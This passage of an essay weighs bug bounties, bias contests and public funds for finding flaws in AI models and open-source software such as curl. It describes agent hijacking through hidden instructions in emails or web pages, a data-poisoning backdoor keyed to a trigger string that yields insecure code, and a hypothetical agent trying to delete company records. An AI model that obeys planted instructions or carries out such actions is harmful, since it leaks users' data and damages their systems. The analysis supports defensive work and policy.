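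The winner, Keith Hoodlet, submitted 150 findings. His *Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias* (2024) describes a chatbot that discriminated against pregnant women and often assumed that senior officers were men. When asked which companies' proposals should go forward, it regularly chose companies with male chief executives who had Anglo-Saxon names.

Even with a legal definition, there were disputes over which findings counted as bias. The organisers rejected some early findings because the chatbot had hedged, for example by describing women as "likely" to be caretakers at home. In other cases the triage staff reproduced Hoodlet's result, but the client said without explanation that it did not consider the answer biased. About a dozen findings lost their valid status after Hoodlet asked for a higher severity rating. This is one competitor's account, and Hoodlet also credits the organisers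 with working hard on something new. The organisers had no established categories of bias to score against, and changed some of the rules before the final round.

Hoodlet's evidence also shows why these reports are hard to judge. In one test, the chatbot picked the same three of five people ten times in a row, which Hoodlet calculated would happen by chance less than 0.06 per cent of the time. But a chatbot that gives the same answer every time may just be consistent. To show bias, the hunter has to swap the names or other personal details and see whether the choice changes with them. Hoodlet eventually worked this way, holding most of a prompt constant and changing the detail under test, but a triager has to check whether each report does the same.

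Kucenko and colleagues could not find the second bias bounty that the department had promised. The department later ran an exercise on medical chatbots with the non-profit Humane Intelligence. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts tested three language models and reported over 800 possible flaws and biases, according to OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*. The statement reproduced there mentions a financial bounty only for the earlier contest. If the clinicians took part without prizes, they may have done so because they expected to use such tools at work. The department planned to turn the findings into standard tests for future suppliers.

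Rumman Chowdhury, who had led the team behind Twitter's contest, went on to lead Humane Intelligence. The organization's *Bias Bounty* lists four sets of challenges between May 2024 and November 2025. In the first, beginners wrote prompts that made language models produce false, biased or misleading answers, while advanced entrants built a program to predict which prompts would do so. Later challenges covered disguised extremist images, where to plant trees in India, and the accessibility of video meetings for neurodivergent people. Each of the first three sets offered about $10,000.

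Many of these challenges asked entrants to build something useful rather than expose a failure in a particular developer's product. Such challenges may advance the field, but they do little to make a reluctant developer learn about its own failures. Most winners whose backgrounds Kucenko and colleagues could trace had worked in AI or other quantitative subjects, even though several contests welcomed people who could not code. The people a system treats badly may notice a problem first and still lose the contest to someone who can measure it better.

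### Who sets the standard

The organisations that ran the Twitter and Defense Department contests also decided what counted as harm. *Bound by the Bounty* (2023) reports on a workshop with queer participants, who often wanted more say in what counts as harm, how to judge entries, how to pay people, and who should fund and run the bounty. They also worried that taking part could expose them to offensive material or reveal their identity. The paper argues that communities should own such bounties and should be able to decide that a bounty is the wrong tool for a particular system.

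A bounty usually starts from a finished product, so a hunter can report that a model misjudges people's gender from their faces, but has no obvious way to report that nobody should build such a model. Community ownership would help, but someone outside the company would have to fund the bounty, and the company would still have to act on the results.

Kenway and colleagues took a more favourable view of bounties, based on interviews with people who run them, a review of earlier work and a case study of Twitter's contest, but they did not recommend simply copying security bounties. AIhub's *Bug bounties for algorithmic harms?* (2022) lists their main recommendations, which include fair pay, some guaranteed public disclosure and serious efforts to recruit people from outside computer science. The Algorithmic Justice League's summary adds that a company needs a "digestive system" for reports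 of harm, meaning staff who can assess and act on them. Many companies had spent years building such a system for security flaws before they opened a bounty.

Another approach is to choose a standard that a computer can check. *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris et al., 2022) proposes a scheme in which a hunter identifies a group of people for whom a model does badly and submits a second model that does better for that group. The developer tests the claim on data the hunter has not seen. If it holds up, the developer uses the new model for that group and keeps the old one for everyone else.

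Suppose a lender's model wrongly predicts whether 20 per cent of applicants will repay. A hunter finds a group, 5 per cent of all applicants, for whom the error rate is 40 per cent, and submits a model that reduces it to 25 per cent. The overall error rate falls by

$$0.05\times(0.40-0.25)=0.0075$$

or three-quarters of a percentage point. If the lender pays $10,000 for each point, the hunter earns $7,500. Total payments can never exceed $200,000, because there are only 20 points of error to remove. Nobody has to argue about whether the report is valid, and the hunter supplies the repair.

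The Algorithmic Justice League's objection about small groups also applies to this way of paying. The same improvement for a group one-tenth the size would earn $750, although a lender could raise the rate for small groups. The scheme also needs correct answers to compare with the model's predictions. Repayment records can supply them for loans, at least for people who received one, but no record shows which face a crop should have kept. The scheme also can't detect bias already in the data. If a bank's records understate what one group earns, a model can match them perfectly and still be unfair. Kucenko and colleagues report that in a trial with 83 students in 36 teams, those who combined their own analysis with automatic searches did better than those who relied on automatic methods alone.

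### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty

For several years, OpenAI refused to pay for reports of flaws in how its models behave. When it opened its first security bounty in 2023, it said that safety problems in a model were "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. It asked people to report them through a separate form that offered no reward.

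On 25 March 2026, OpenAI opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that could cause real harm but did not qualify as security flaws. Much of it concerns agents that browse websites, read email or take other actions for a user. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or message, and an agent that reads them may follow them and send the attacker the user's private data. The bounty covers this kind of hijacking and other harmful actions by agents. It also covers leaks of OpenAI's confidential information and ways to evade its account controls, such as bans or limits on automated use.

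The programme excludes rude language, answers that anyone could find with a search engine, and jailbreaks, which OpenAI deals with in its private biology bounties. It does not list bias, but OpenAI will consider unlisted flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and come with "actionable, discrete remediation steps", which is close to the condition it gave in 2023. A hunter who finds that an agent can be hijacked can often suggest a specific block, but it is much harder to suggest one for a model that has learned from millions of documents that officers are men. Twitter's eventual fix was to crop fewer pictures, which a hunter could have recommended but not supplied as a patch.

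Brundage and co-authors had suggested that a bounty could also pay for valuable information that does not lead to an immediate fix. A developer that knows its model discriminates against pregnant women can work on the problem and meanwhile warn customers not to use the model for hiring. Requiring a discrete fix saves the developer trouble but makes the programme a poor way to learn about harms that need a redesign.

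Google draws the boundary in a similar place. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, published on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2026, reports that Google's AI bounty pays up to $20,000 for attacks such as making a product take harmful actions, making it leak private data, or stealing a whole model. The reward depends on the kind of flaw and the importance of the product. Google excludes jailbreaks and false answers. Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* reports that Microsoft has also extended its bounties to AI. When an agent leaks somebody's email, triagers have a definite event to reproduce, which is probably a better explanation for developers' interest in such flaws than a belief that bias matters less.

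### Are the rewards too low?

The forum post criticises these programmes as too narrow and unambitious. According to the post, OpenAI had rewarded only six safety flaws, and the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The table compares those rewards with others that OpenAI and Google offer.

| Bounty | Top reward | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety flaws | $7,500 | $500 in the first few days, $250 by June 2026 |
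| OpenAI, security flaws | $100,000, or up to $172,000 with bonuses (November 2026) | $591 in early 2026 |
| OpenAI, universal jailbreaks in biology | $25,000 in June 2026, $50,000 from July | Not published |
| Google, flaws in AI products | $20,000 | Not given in the forum post |

The complaint is fair about the top rewards. At $50 an hour, $7,500 covers an average search of up to 150 hours, and $100,000 covers one of up to 2,000. OpenAI has also widened the gap. It raised its highest security reward from $20,000 to $100,000 before the safety bounty opened, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities*. In November 2026 it raised the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical security flaws more than fourfold on average. An ordinary critical flaw now earns up to $30,000 before bonuses, and only exceptional ones can reach $172,000,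 according to Pogorelec (2026), *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*.

Typical payments were much closer. The first two safety rewards averaged $500, compared with $591 for security flaws at the time. The later safety rewards were lower, but half a dozen payments are too few to show how OpenAI treats a serious find. Some of the most serious finds may not be among these payments, because OpenAI's staff can move a report to the security programme if it fits better there.

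The post also makes rewards look rarer than they were by dating the programme to July 2025. OpenAI opened it to the public in March 2026, so the six rewards came in about three months, or two a month. The security bounty had rewarded 417 flaws in roughly three years, about 12 a month. According to the post, the most likely reason for the low number of rewards is that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust, but too few people may have known about the programme, or OpenAI may have been interpreting the rules narrowly to save money.

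Outsiders can't tell which of these explanations is right, which supports the post's complaint about opaque decisions. OpenAI publishes the categories it covers and some examples, but the post found no account of which reports it had accepted or rejected, or why. Six rewards from ten reports would suggest that few people were looking, while six from a thousand would suggest either many poor reports or a very strict developer. OpenAI could publish the number of reports and a few rejected examples without describing any attack that still works, and hunters would then waste less time on claims that have no chance of a reward.

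### The rule that shuts out rare flaws

The post's strongest complaint is that OpenAI requires an attack that hijacks an agent to succeed at least 50 per cent of the time. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so an attack may work on one attempt and fail on the next. The post calls the threshold far too high because an attack that succeeds only occasionally can still do a lot of damage.

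In OpenAI's announcement, the 50 per cent rule applies only to hijacking by a third party, but the post treats it as a rule for the whole programme. Under the detailed rules, which the post also quotes, flaws should be "consistently reproducible", but less reliable ones can qualify if the effect is serious and the researcher can show that it was not a fluke. SecurityWeek reports that the top reward of $7,500 is for consistently reproducible flaws of high severity. Outside the hijacking category, a hunter whose attack is dangerous but rarely works therefore has some chance of payment, but cannot know how likely it is.

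The criticism seems right for hijacking itself. Suppose an attacker emails the same hidden instructions to 10,000 people whose agents read their mail, and the attack works 1 per cent of the time. About 100 people would lose their data. Sending more emails costs the attacker almost nothing, so a low success rate offers little protection.

The rule probably exists to limit the time spent on triage. If an attack works half the time, a triager who tries it five times has a 97 per cent chance of seeing it work at least once. If it works 1 per cent of the time, reaching the same confidence would take about 350 attempts. A triager who stopped after 20 would see nothing in 82 per cent of cases, and could not then tell the report from an invented one.

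But a script can make 350 attempts without anyone watching. OpenAI could ask the hunter for a script that runs the attack many times on a test account and records every result, then rerun the script on its own machines. The reward could depend on how often the attack succeeds and how much harm each success would do, with no fixed minimum rate. Hunters would do more work for rare flaws, which seems reasonable, and OpenAI would hear about attacks that could hurt thousands of people.

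### When a contest works better than a price for each flaw

Paying for each flaw works for hijacked agents because the developer can say in advance what counts, and can usually tell whether two reports describe the same problem. Neither is easy with bias. Hoodlet could have shown the same assumption, that officers are men, in stories about a promotion, a training course and a dozen other settings. A developer that paid for each finding would have to decide whether these were one flaw or several. Even at $250 each, Hoodlet's 150 findings would have cost $37,500, more than the contest's whole budget. Paying only for the underlying cause would avoid that, but nobody may know the cause until long after the hunter sends the report.

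In a contest, judges can reward one well-supported pattern over dozens of loosely related examples. They can compare entries that have little in common, like those on white hair and Arabic script in Twitter's contest, and they don't need a complete list of harms beforehand. The developer also knows the total cost in advance, which makes a contest easier for a cautious company to try.

The main drawback is that most entrants work for nothing. Twitter's $7,000 came to about $230 for each of its 30 or so entries, less than five hours' pay at $50 an hour. Enthusiasts may accept that once, especially if the company is well known and they have a conference audience, but people with less spare time, who may include many of those the system harms, are likely to stay away. A contest could pay a modest sum for every entry that meets a basic standard of evidence, much as the Defense Department paid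 $250 for qualifying, and keep the larger prizes for the best.

The judges should also be independent of the developer. An outside panel that publishes its scores and reasons can't make everyone agree about fairness, but it would stop the sponsor from rejecting an awkward finding without explanation, as happened to Hoodlet.

A contest lasts a few weeks, and developers change their models much more often than they hold contests. They can keep some of the benefit by turning the best entries into tests and running them on each new version. These tests also make it practical again to pay for each flaw. For example, once a panel has accepted that swapping a man's name for a woman's should not change who gets officer training, a developer can publish that test and pay anyone who finds a new case where the model fails it.

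## Which failures go unsearched, and who could pay for the search?

A bounty, whether paid for each flaw or run as a contest, requires somebody willing to pay and a product that outsiders can test. For many serious failures, one or the other is missing, and some discoveries reach only one of the companies that need them.

| Why the search or the learning falls short | Example |
|---|---|
| Everybody uses the code and nobody pays for it | A flaw in free software that volunteers maintain |
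| The developer does not want reports | A company with no way for outsiders to report a flaw |
| Outsiders cannot reach the failure | A fault in an AI model that a company uses only internally |
| Nobody can safely demonstrate the failure | An AI agent that shuts down part of a power grid |
| The finder tells only one of the developers affected | A jailbreak that works on several companies' models |

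### Code that everybody uses

Log4j is a free tool that other programs use to keep records of what they do. By 2021 Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon had all built it into their products, while a small group of volunteers maintained it. In November of that year a researcher told the volunteers about a flaw that let attackers run their own code on other people's machines. The flaw had been there since 2013, according to Ellis and Bollampalli's *Bug Bounties and FOSS*. Any of the large companies could have paid for a search years earlier, but the others would have benefited without paying.

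curl is in the same position. In *The pressure* (2026), published in May, Stenberg asked companies that use curl to buy support contracts, so that the project could pay more developers. He put the number of installations at perhaps 30 billion and said that reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate. He also predicted that little would change. He envied projects whose worst bug had "made the world burn for a while", because some of them had then received enough money to hire staff. If he is right, the users of shared software tend to pay after the accident.

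Companies can already fund curl indirectly by buying support from wolfSSL, Stenberg's employer, according to heise online's *Open-source developers are working themselves sick on AI bugs*. Few of curl's users seem to do so. Stenberg wrote in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) that Apple has shipped curl with its computers since 2001 and has never sponsored it.

curl's break from reports, from 1 July to 3 August 2026, gave companies a reason to reconsider. The project closed its reporting form, but customers with support contracts kept their full service. Stenberg's announcement, *curl summer of bliss* (2026), told anyone worried about an emergency that the team would read about it in August, or earlier for those who bought a contract. No new company bought one, and in *What the bliss taught us* (2026) Stenberg concluded that commercial users had not been worried.

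The companies may not have been worried, but the break was a poor test of that. They had about two weeks' notice, which is little time to approve a contract. A contract also bought help but not exclusive protection. Curl would still release its next fixes to everyone for free, so even a worried company would have preferred that another one pay.

In mid-August a new customer did ask for security fixes for older versions of curl, which it could not get for free. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* emails of August 2026 describe a plan to charge for this work and keep the releases private. Before its October release, curl also planned to warn paying customers about a severe flaw ahead of the public. One new customer is weak evidence, but companies seem more willing to pay for a benefit that others can't share. The drawback is that companies that don't pay stay exposed for longer.

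### The Internet Bug Bounty

The Internet Bug Bounty (IBB) tried to get users of free software to share the cost of searching it for bugs. It supplied the rewards for much of curl's bounty. HackerOne, which runs the IBB, dates the program's launch to 2013. In 2017 Facebook, the Ford Foundation and GitHub gave it a total of $300,000 (Kerner, 2017, *Internet Bug Bounty Raises New Funding to Improve Open-Source Security*).

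In 2021 HackerOne invited its customers to contribute 1 to 10 per cent of their existing bounty spending to the IBB. HackerOne (2021) named Elastic, Facebook, Figma, GitHub, Shopify and TikTok as partners. By then the IBB had paid $900,000 for more than 1,000 flaws, or about $900 each. The total had passed $1.5 million by spring 2026, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. That is about $120,000 a year for some of the most widely used software in the world, less than Google's main programme was paying each month in late 2024.

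The IBB paid for a flaw only after the project's maintainers had confirmed it, repaired it and published an advisory. This rule gave hunters a reason to care about the repair, which most bounties do not, and spared the fund from checking reports. The maintainers still had to check every report, including the false ones, which earned nobody anything. The finder received 80 per cent of the reward and the project 20 per cent, so a $1,000 reward brought the project $200, enough for four hours' work at $50 an hour. Even in its better periods, curl spent roughly 11 hours checking reports for each real flaw, before writing the repair.

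HackerOne (2026) stopped accepting new submissions to the IBB on 27 March 2026. It explained that people were using AI to find flaws faster than open-source projects could fix them, and that it needed to reconsider the incentives. The pause spread to other bounties because several projects depended on the same fund. Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript programs, had offered rewards through the IBB since 2016. It announced that it was pausing its own bounty because it had no budget to replace the money.

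Ellis and Bollampalli studied the IBB before the flood of AI-written reports, using its public records and 62 interviews with people involved in bounties or open-source software. Several maintainers liked the program. Stenberg told the researchers that the bounty had exposed more flaws than curl's paid security audits, at a far lower cost. He had started it partly because a contributor planned to leave curl and earn a living from bug bounties elsewhere.

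But the IBB did not bring projects many lasting helpers. Of the 340 hunters with a successful report in the public records, 61 per cent had only one. Some maintainers worried that paying hunters would annoy the unpaid volunteers who did everything else. Ellis and Bollampalli recommend that companies using open-source software fund its bounties, but only for projects that already have good security practices and enough people to handle reports. For other projects, they recommend spending the money on maintenance.

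Their interviews support that advice better than their statistics do. They say that well-maintained projects repair known flaws faster, and tested this by using maintenance records to predict whether a project would be in the fastest, middle or slowest third for repair speed. Their best prediction was right about 40 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. The case for paying maintainers rests more on the experience of curl, which was plainly short of people to deal with reports.

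### When the developer does not want to know

Some companies could afford a bounty but prefer not to hear about their flaws. In 2015, 94 per cent of the companies in the Forbes Global 2000 gave researchers no formal way to report a flaw. Frei and Rochford (2021), in *The Case for a Bug Bounty Program of Last Resort*, proposed that a government or an industry association should buy flaws in important software, whoever made it. The buyer would follow the usual rules of coordinated disclosure, so it could publish a flaw if the developer ignored the report. Because the buyer would pay the reward, the developer could not use it to buy the researcher's silence.

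Frei and Rochford would pay $50,000 for a flaw of medium severity, $150,000 for a high one and $250,000 for a critical one. They calculated that, at these prices, a fund would have spent $1.73 billion on the flaws published in 2020 in the products of the 500 developers with the most published flaws. Those developers accounted for 81 per cent of all published flaws. Assuming that cybercrime costs the world $1,000 billion a year, the fund would pay for itself by preventing 0.17 per cent of those losses, although they suggest a more cautious threshold of 0.5 per cent. Estimates of the losses vary enormously, and at $100 billion, the lowest figure they mention, the fund would have to prevent 1.7 per cent to break even.

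This calculation covers only flaws that people had already found and published, mostly for much smaller rewards or none. Paying more for the same flaws would prevent nothing, so the benefit has to come from finding more flaws or finding the same ones earlier. If the high prices doubled the number of flaws reported, the bill would be about $3.5 billion, or $233,000 for each additional flaw.

That might still be a good bargain, but a fund that promises fixed prices can't know how much it will owe. AI tools have made this risk much larger since 2021. Stenberg announced that curl's October 2026 release would fix 22 flaws, one of them of high severity. If ten of the others had counted as medium, the fund would have owed $650,000 for that release, several times what curl's bounty paid out in total. A fund would need an annual budget and the right to lower its prices, as Google did for Chrome.

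It is also unclear who should contribute. Frei and Rochford calculated what each developer would spend to buy the flaws in its own software. Microsoft would have spent 0.11 per cent of its revenue, while Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, would have spent 11 per cent. Debian, another free operating system, had no revenue. Somebody else would therefore have to pay to search much of the software that most needs it. Frei and Rochford expect few companies to join an industry scheme unless a regulator requires it. They leave open who would run the fund, enforce its rules and measure its success.

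A company that already runs a bounty might also close it once a public fund offered to pay instead. And a developer that doesn't want to hear about a flaw may not repair it. The fund could publish the flaw after a deadline to put pressure on the developer, but this would also tell attackers about it. Buying reports therefore works best alongside a legal duty to repair serious flaws.

### Failures that outsiders cannot reach

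A company may use an AI model internally long before releasing it, or without ever releasing it, so outside bounty hunters can't search it for failures. The company could open a bounty to its staff, but a reward for each flaw would tempt the people who build the model to leave flaws in it. It could instead invite vetted outsiders into its offices and pay them by the day, whether or not they found anything. The company would then also have a record of any search that found nothing.

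Other failures are in products that anyone can use but can't be seen without the model's training data or its weights, the numbers that training produces. Suppose somebody has planted examples in the training data that make a model write insecure code whenever a prompt contains a particular string of 12 lower-case letters and digits. There are about 4.7 billion billion such strings, so a hunter trying a million a second would need about 150,000 years to try them all. Someone with the training data might find the planted examples in an afternoon by looking for odd strings that keep recurring. A developer could let a few trusted hunters search the data on its own machines, but this would reveal one of its most valuable secrets to them.

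Failures can also be too rare for a bounty hunter to find. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice once in ten million conversations, a hunter who holds 10,000 conversations has a one-in-a-thousand chance of seeing it. A developer whose chatbot holds 50 million conversations a day could find about five cases daily if it looked for them. A hunter who did see the failure might still earn nothing, because a rule like OpenAI's, which requires some attacks to work at least half the time, would exclude it. The developer could pay users who report a harmful answer from an ordinary conversation and agree to share the record. It would then draw on millions of people's experience, but it would also receive many reports that it couldn't reproduce.

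Harm that builds up slowly is even harder to find with bounties. If a chatbot makes some people dependent on it over six months, a hunter can't discover this in a week, and few would work for six months on the chance of a reward. A research grant suits this kind of failure better because it pays for the time whatever the result. Google's grants for unsuccessful searches work the same way, though even the largest would cover less than two weeks of this work.

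### Failures too dangerous to demonstrate

A bounty hunter can prove that a flaw exists by breaking into a test account, which hurts nobody. But bounties do not work when the only convincing proof is the disaster itself. If the only way to prove that an agent could shut down a power grid were to let it do so, a hunter would have to cause a blackout to earn a $50,000 reward. The rules would have to forbid that, so no hunter could qualify, and raising the reward would not help.

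Waiting for the failure to happen by itself is no better. The kettle's owners learned a lot from trouble-free years only because a bad kettle failed fairly often. If a bad design failed once a century, ten trouble-free years would lower their estimate of the chance that the design is bad only from 30 to 28 per cent. The firms in the Breakdowns model are willing to experiment partly because they can go back to the safe option after a breakdown, but going back prevents little harm when the first failure does most of it.

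A bounty can still cover safer events that provide some evidence about the dangerous one, such as a failure in a simulation. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a design is dangerous, and a simulated test fails 80 per cent of dangerous designs and 10 per cent of sound ones. A failure raises the chance of danger to 47 per cent, and a pass lowers it to about 2 per cent.

Paying for simulated failures makes them more common but less informative. Hunters will look for mistakes in the simulation as well as in the design, much as some participants in Anthropic's first bounty exploited its marking scheme. If they produced a failure for every dangerous design but also for half of the sound ones, a failure would raise the estimated chance that a design is dangerous only to 18 per cent. The developer should therefore pay in full only when the hunter can explain why the failure would also happen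 outside the simulation. A smaller reward for exposing a mistake in the simulation would also be worthwhile, since the developer relies on the simulation.

Near misses are another substitute. An agent might try to delete a company's records, for example, and fail only because it lacks permission. If one such attempt in 200 would get past the safeguards, ten attempts a year would imply an accident about once in 20 years. The company could learn this within a year, without losing any records. The estimate depends heavily on the one-in-200 figure, which is hard to know when there have been no accidents. A developer should pay only people who notice near misses, such as customers, not people who can easily cause them.

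Hunters can also attack a weaker or harmless version of the product, much as those in Anthropic's first bounty worked on questions with harmless answers. A developer could give an agent a copy of a company's network filled with invented data, and pay anyone who gets the agent to damage the copy. A failure in this test is a good reason to delay release, but finding none is weaker evidence that the product is safe, because a stronger model or a real network may fail in ways that the test version can't.

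### One flaw, several developers

Some attacks work on many developers' AI models, but bounty rules can discourage a hunter who reports such an attack to one company from telling the others. Anthropic's agreement with its bounty participants covers all jailbreaks, so a hunter who has reported one to Anthropic may not be free to warn OpenAI.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) called for standard reports of AI flaws, programmes that accept a wide range of flaws, and a shared system for sending each report to every organisation it concerns. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) presented a reporting system along these lines, after comparing 12 existing systems, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The existing forms had between seven and 53 fields, and only three of the systems allowed anonymous reports. Recipients did not normally pass reports on, so a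 bounty hunter whose attack worked on ten models might have had to fill in ten different forms.

FLARE-AI replaces these with one form, which has six required fields and can go to several developers, security coordinators and public databases at once. Longpre and colleagues designed it with advice from 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and report that the organisations on its routing list have committed to taking part. This is progress, but it relies on hunters to share what they find. The developers have not promised to tell one another about flaws found through their own bounties, and a hunter who can choose between the shared form and a private bounty of $50,000 will usually take the bounty. Developers could remove this conflict between sharing and getting paid by letting hunters, or an independent coordinator, warn other affected companies a few days after the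 first report.

Sharing reports also has drawbacks. If each of ten recipients has a 2 per cent chance of leaking an unrepaired flaw, there is an 18 per cent chance that at least one will. A false report sent to ten companies can waste ten teams' time. Some evidence is also illegal to possess, such as sexual images of children that a model has produced. Only one of the 12 existing systems gave hunters guidance about handling such material, though FLARE-AI also does. A coordinator that checked each report once before passing it on would reduce the wasted work and could limit the details each company received.

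Researchers who test models without an invitation also risk a lawsuit or a banned account, because many developers' terms of use forbid the behaviour that exposes flaws. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) asks developers to commit not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for good-faith research that follows the rules for disclosure.

Developers have a fair objection to the second commitment. They ban accounts to stop misuse, and a request for help with a weapon looks the same whether it comes from a researcher or a criminal. Longpre and co-authors suggested that developers could let independent bodies, such as universities, decide who gets protected access, or offer a proper appeal to people who lose their accounts. Vetting by independent bodies would answer most of the objection, but it would exclude newcomers without connections. An appeal would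 help them only after they had lost access.

The legal commitment is easier to adopt. disclose.io's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards & Tools* offers lawyer-reviewed wording that any organisation can use, though it covers security research in general. HackerOne's records of programme rules now have a separate entry for an AI safe harbour. But one developer's promise doesn't bind any other, which matters when a researcher wants to test the same attack on several models.

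### Who could pay

Companies search too little for failures because other firms can learn from the results for free, customers bear much of the harm, and bad news hurts the company that reveals it. Possible funders differ in which of these problems they can correct.

| Payer | Other firms learn for free | Customers bear the harm | Bad news hurts the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | No help | Helps if the law makes the developer pay for the harm | No help |
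| Industry pool | Helps if enough firms join | Little help unless customers join too | Helps if all members publish on the same terms |
| Government | Helps, because taxpayers share the cost | Helps | Helps if it can publish without the developer's consent |
| Insurer | Helps if it covers many users of the same component | Helps up to the limit of its policies | Helps if its policies cover the cost of bad news |

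A pool can work without every firm joining. In the earlier example, 50 firms would each save 5 from a test that cost 6, so any two could split the cost and still save money. If the test cost 200, at least 40 would have to join, and each would hope to be among the ten that didn't. This may be why the IBB could run for years on a few companies' contributions but stayed so small. A pool that also paid maintainers properly for checking and repairs would need many more members.

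An insurer has a more direct interest in searching. If it covers 20 of the 50 firms, the same test saves it up to 100 in claims. It can also require its customers to install the repair. But rival insurers benefit from the search too. And no insurer loses more than its policies promise to pay, so insurers are least useful against the largest disasters. For example, if a flaw would do $10 million of harm and the policy limit is $2 million, the formula for the best reward gives about $105,000. That leaves a risk of 4.8 per cent, compared with 2.2 per cent if the payer bore the whole loss.

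A government can take the whole harm into account, so it is the natural payer for disaster simulations and for software whose makers have no money. But hunters may not trust it, because governments also buy flaws to use them, as the FBI did to get into an iPhone. An agency that buys flaws for repair would need to be separate from those that buy them for spying, and would need a legal duty to tell developers about them. A government can also require a company to let inspectors test a model the company uses only internally, which bounties for outside hunters cannot do.
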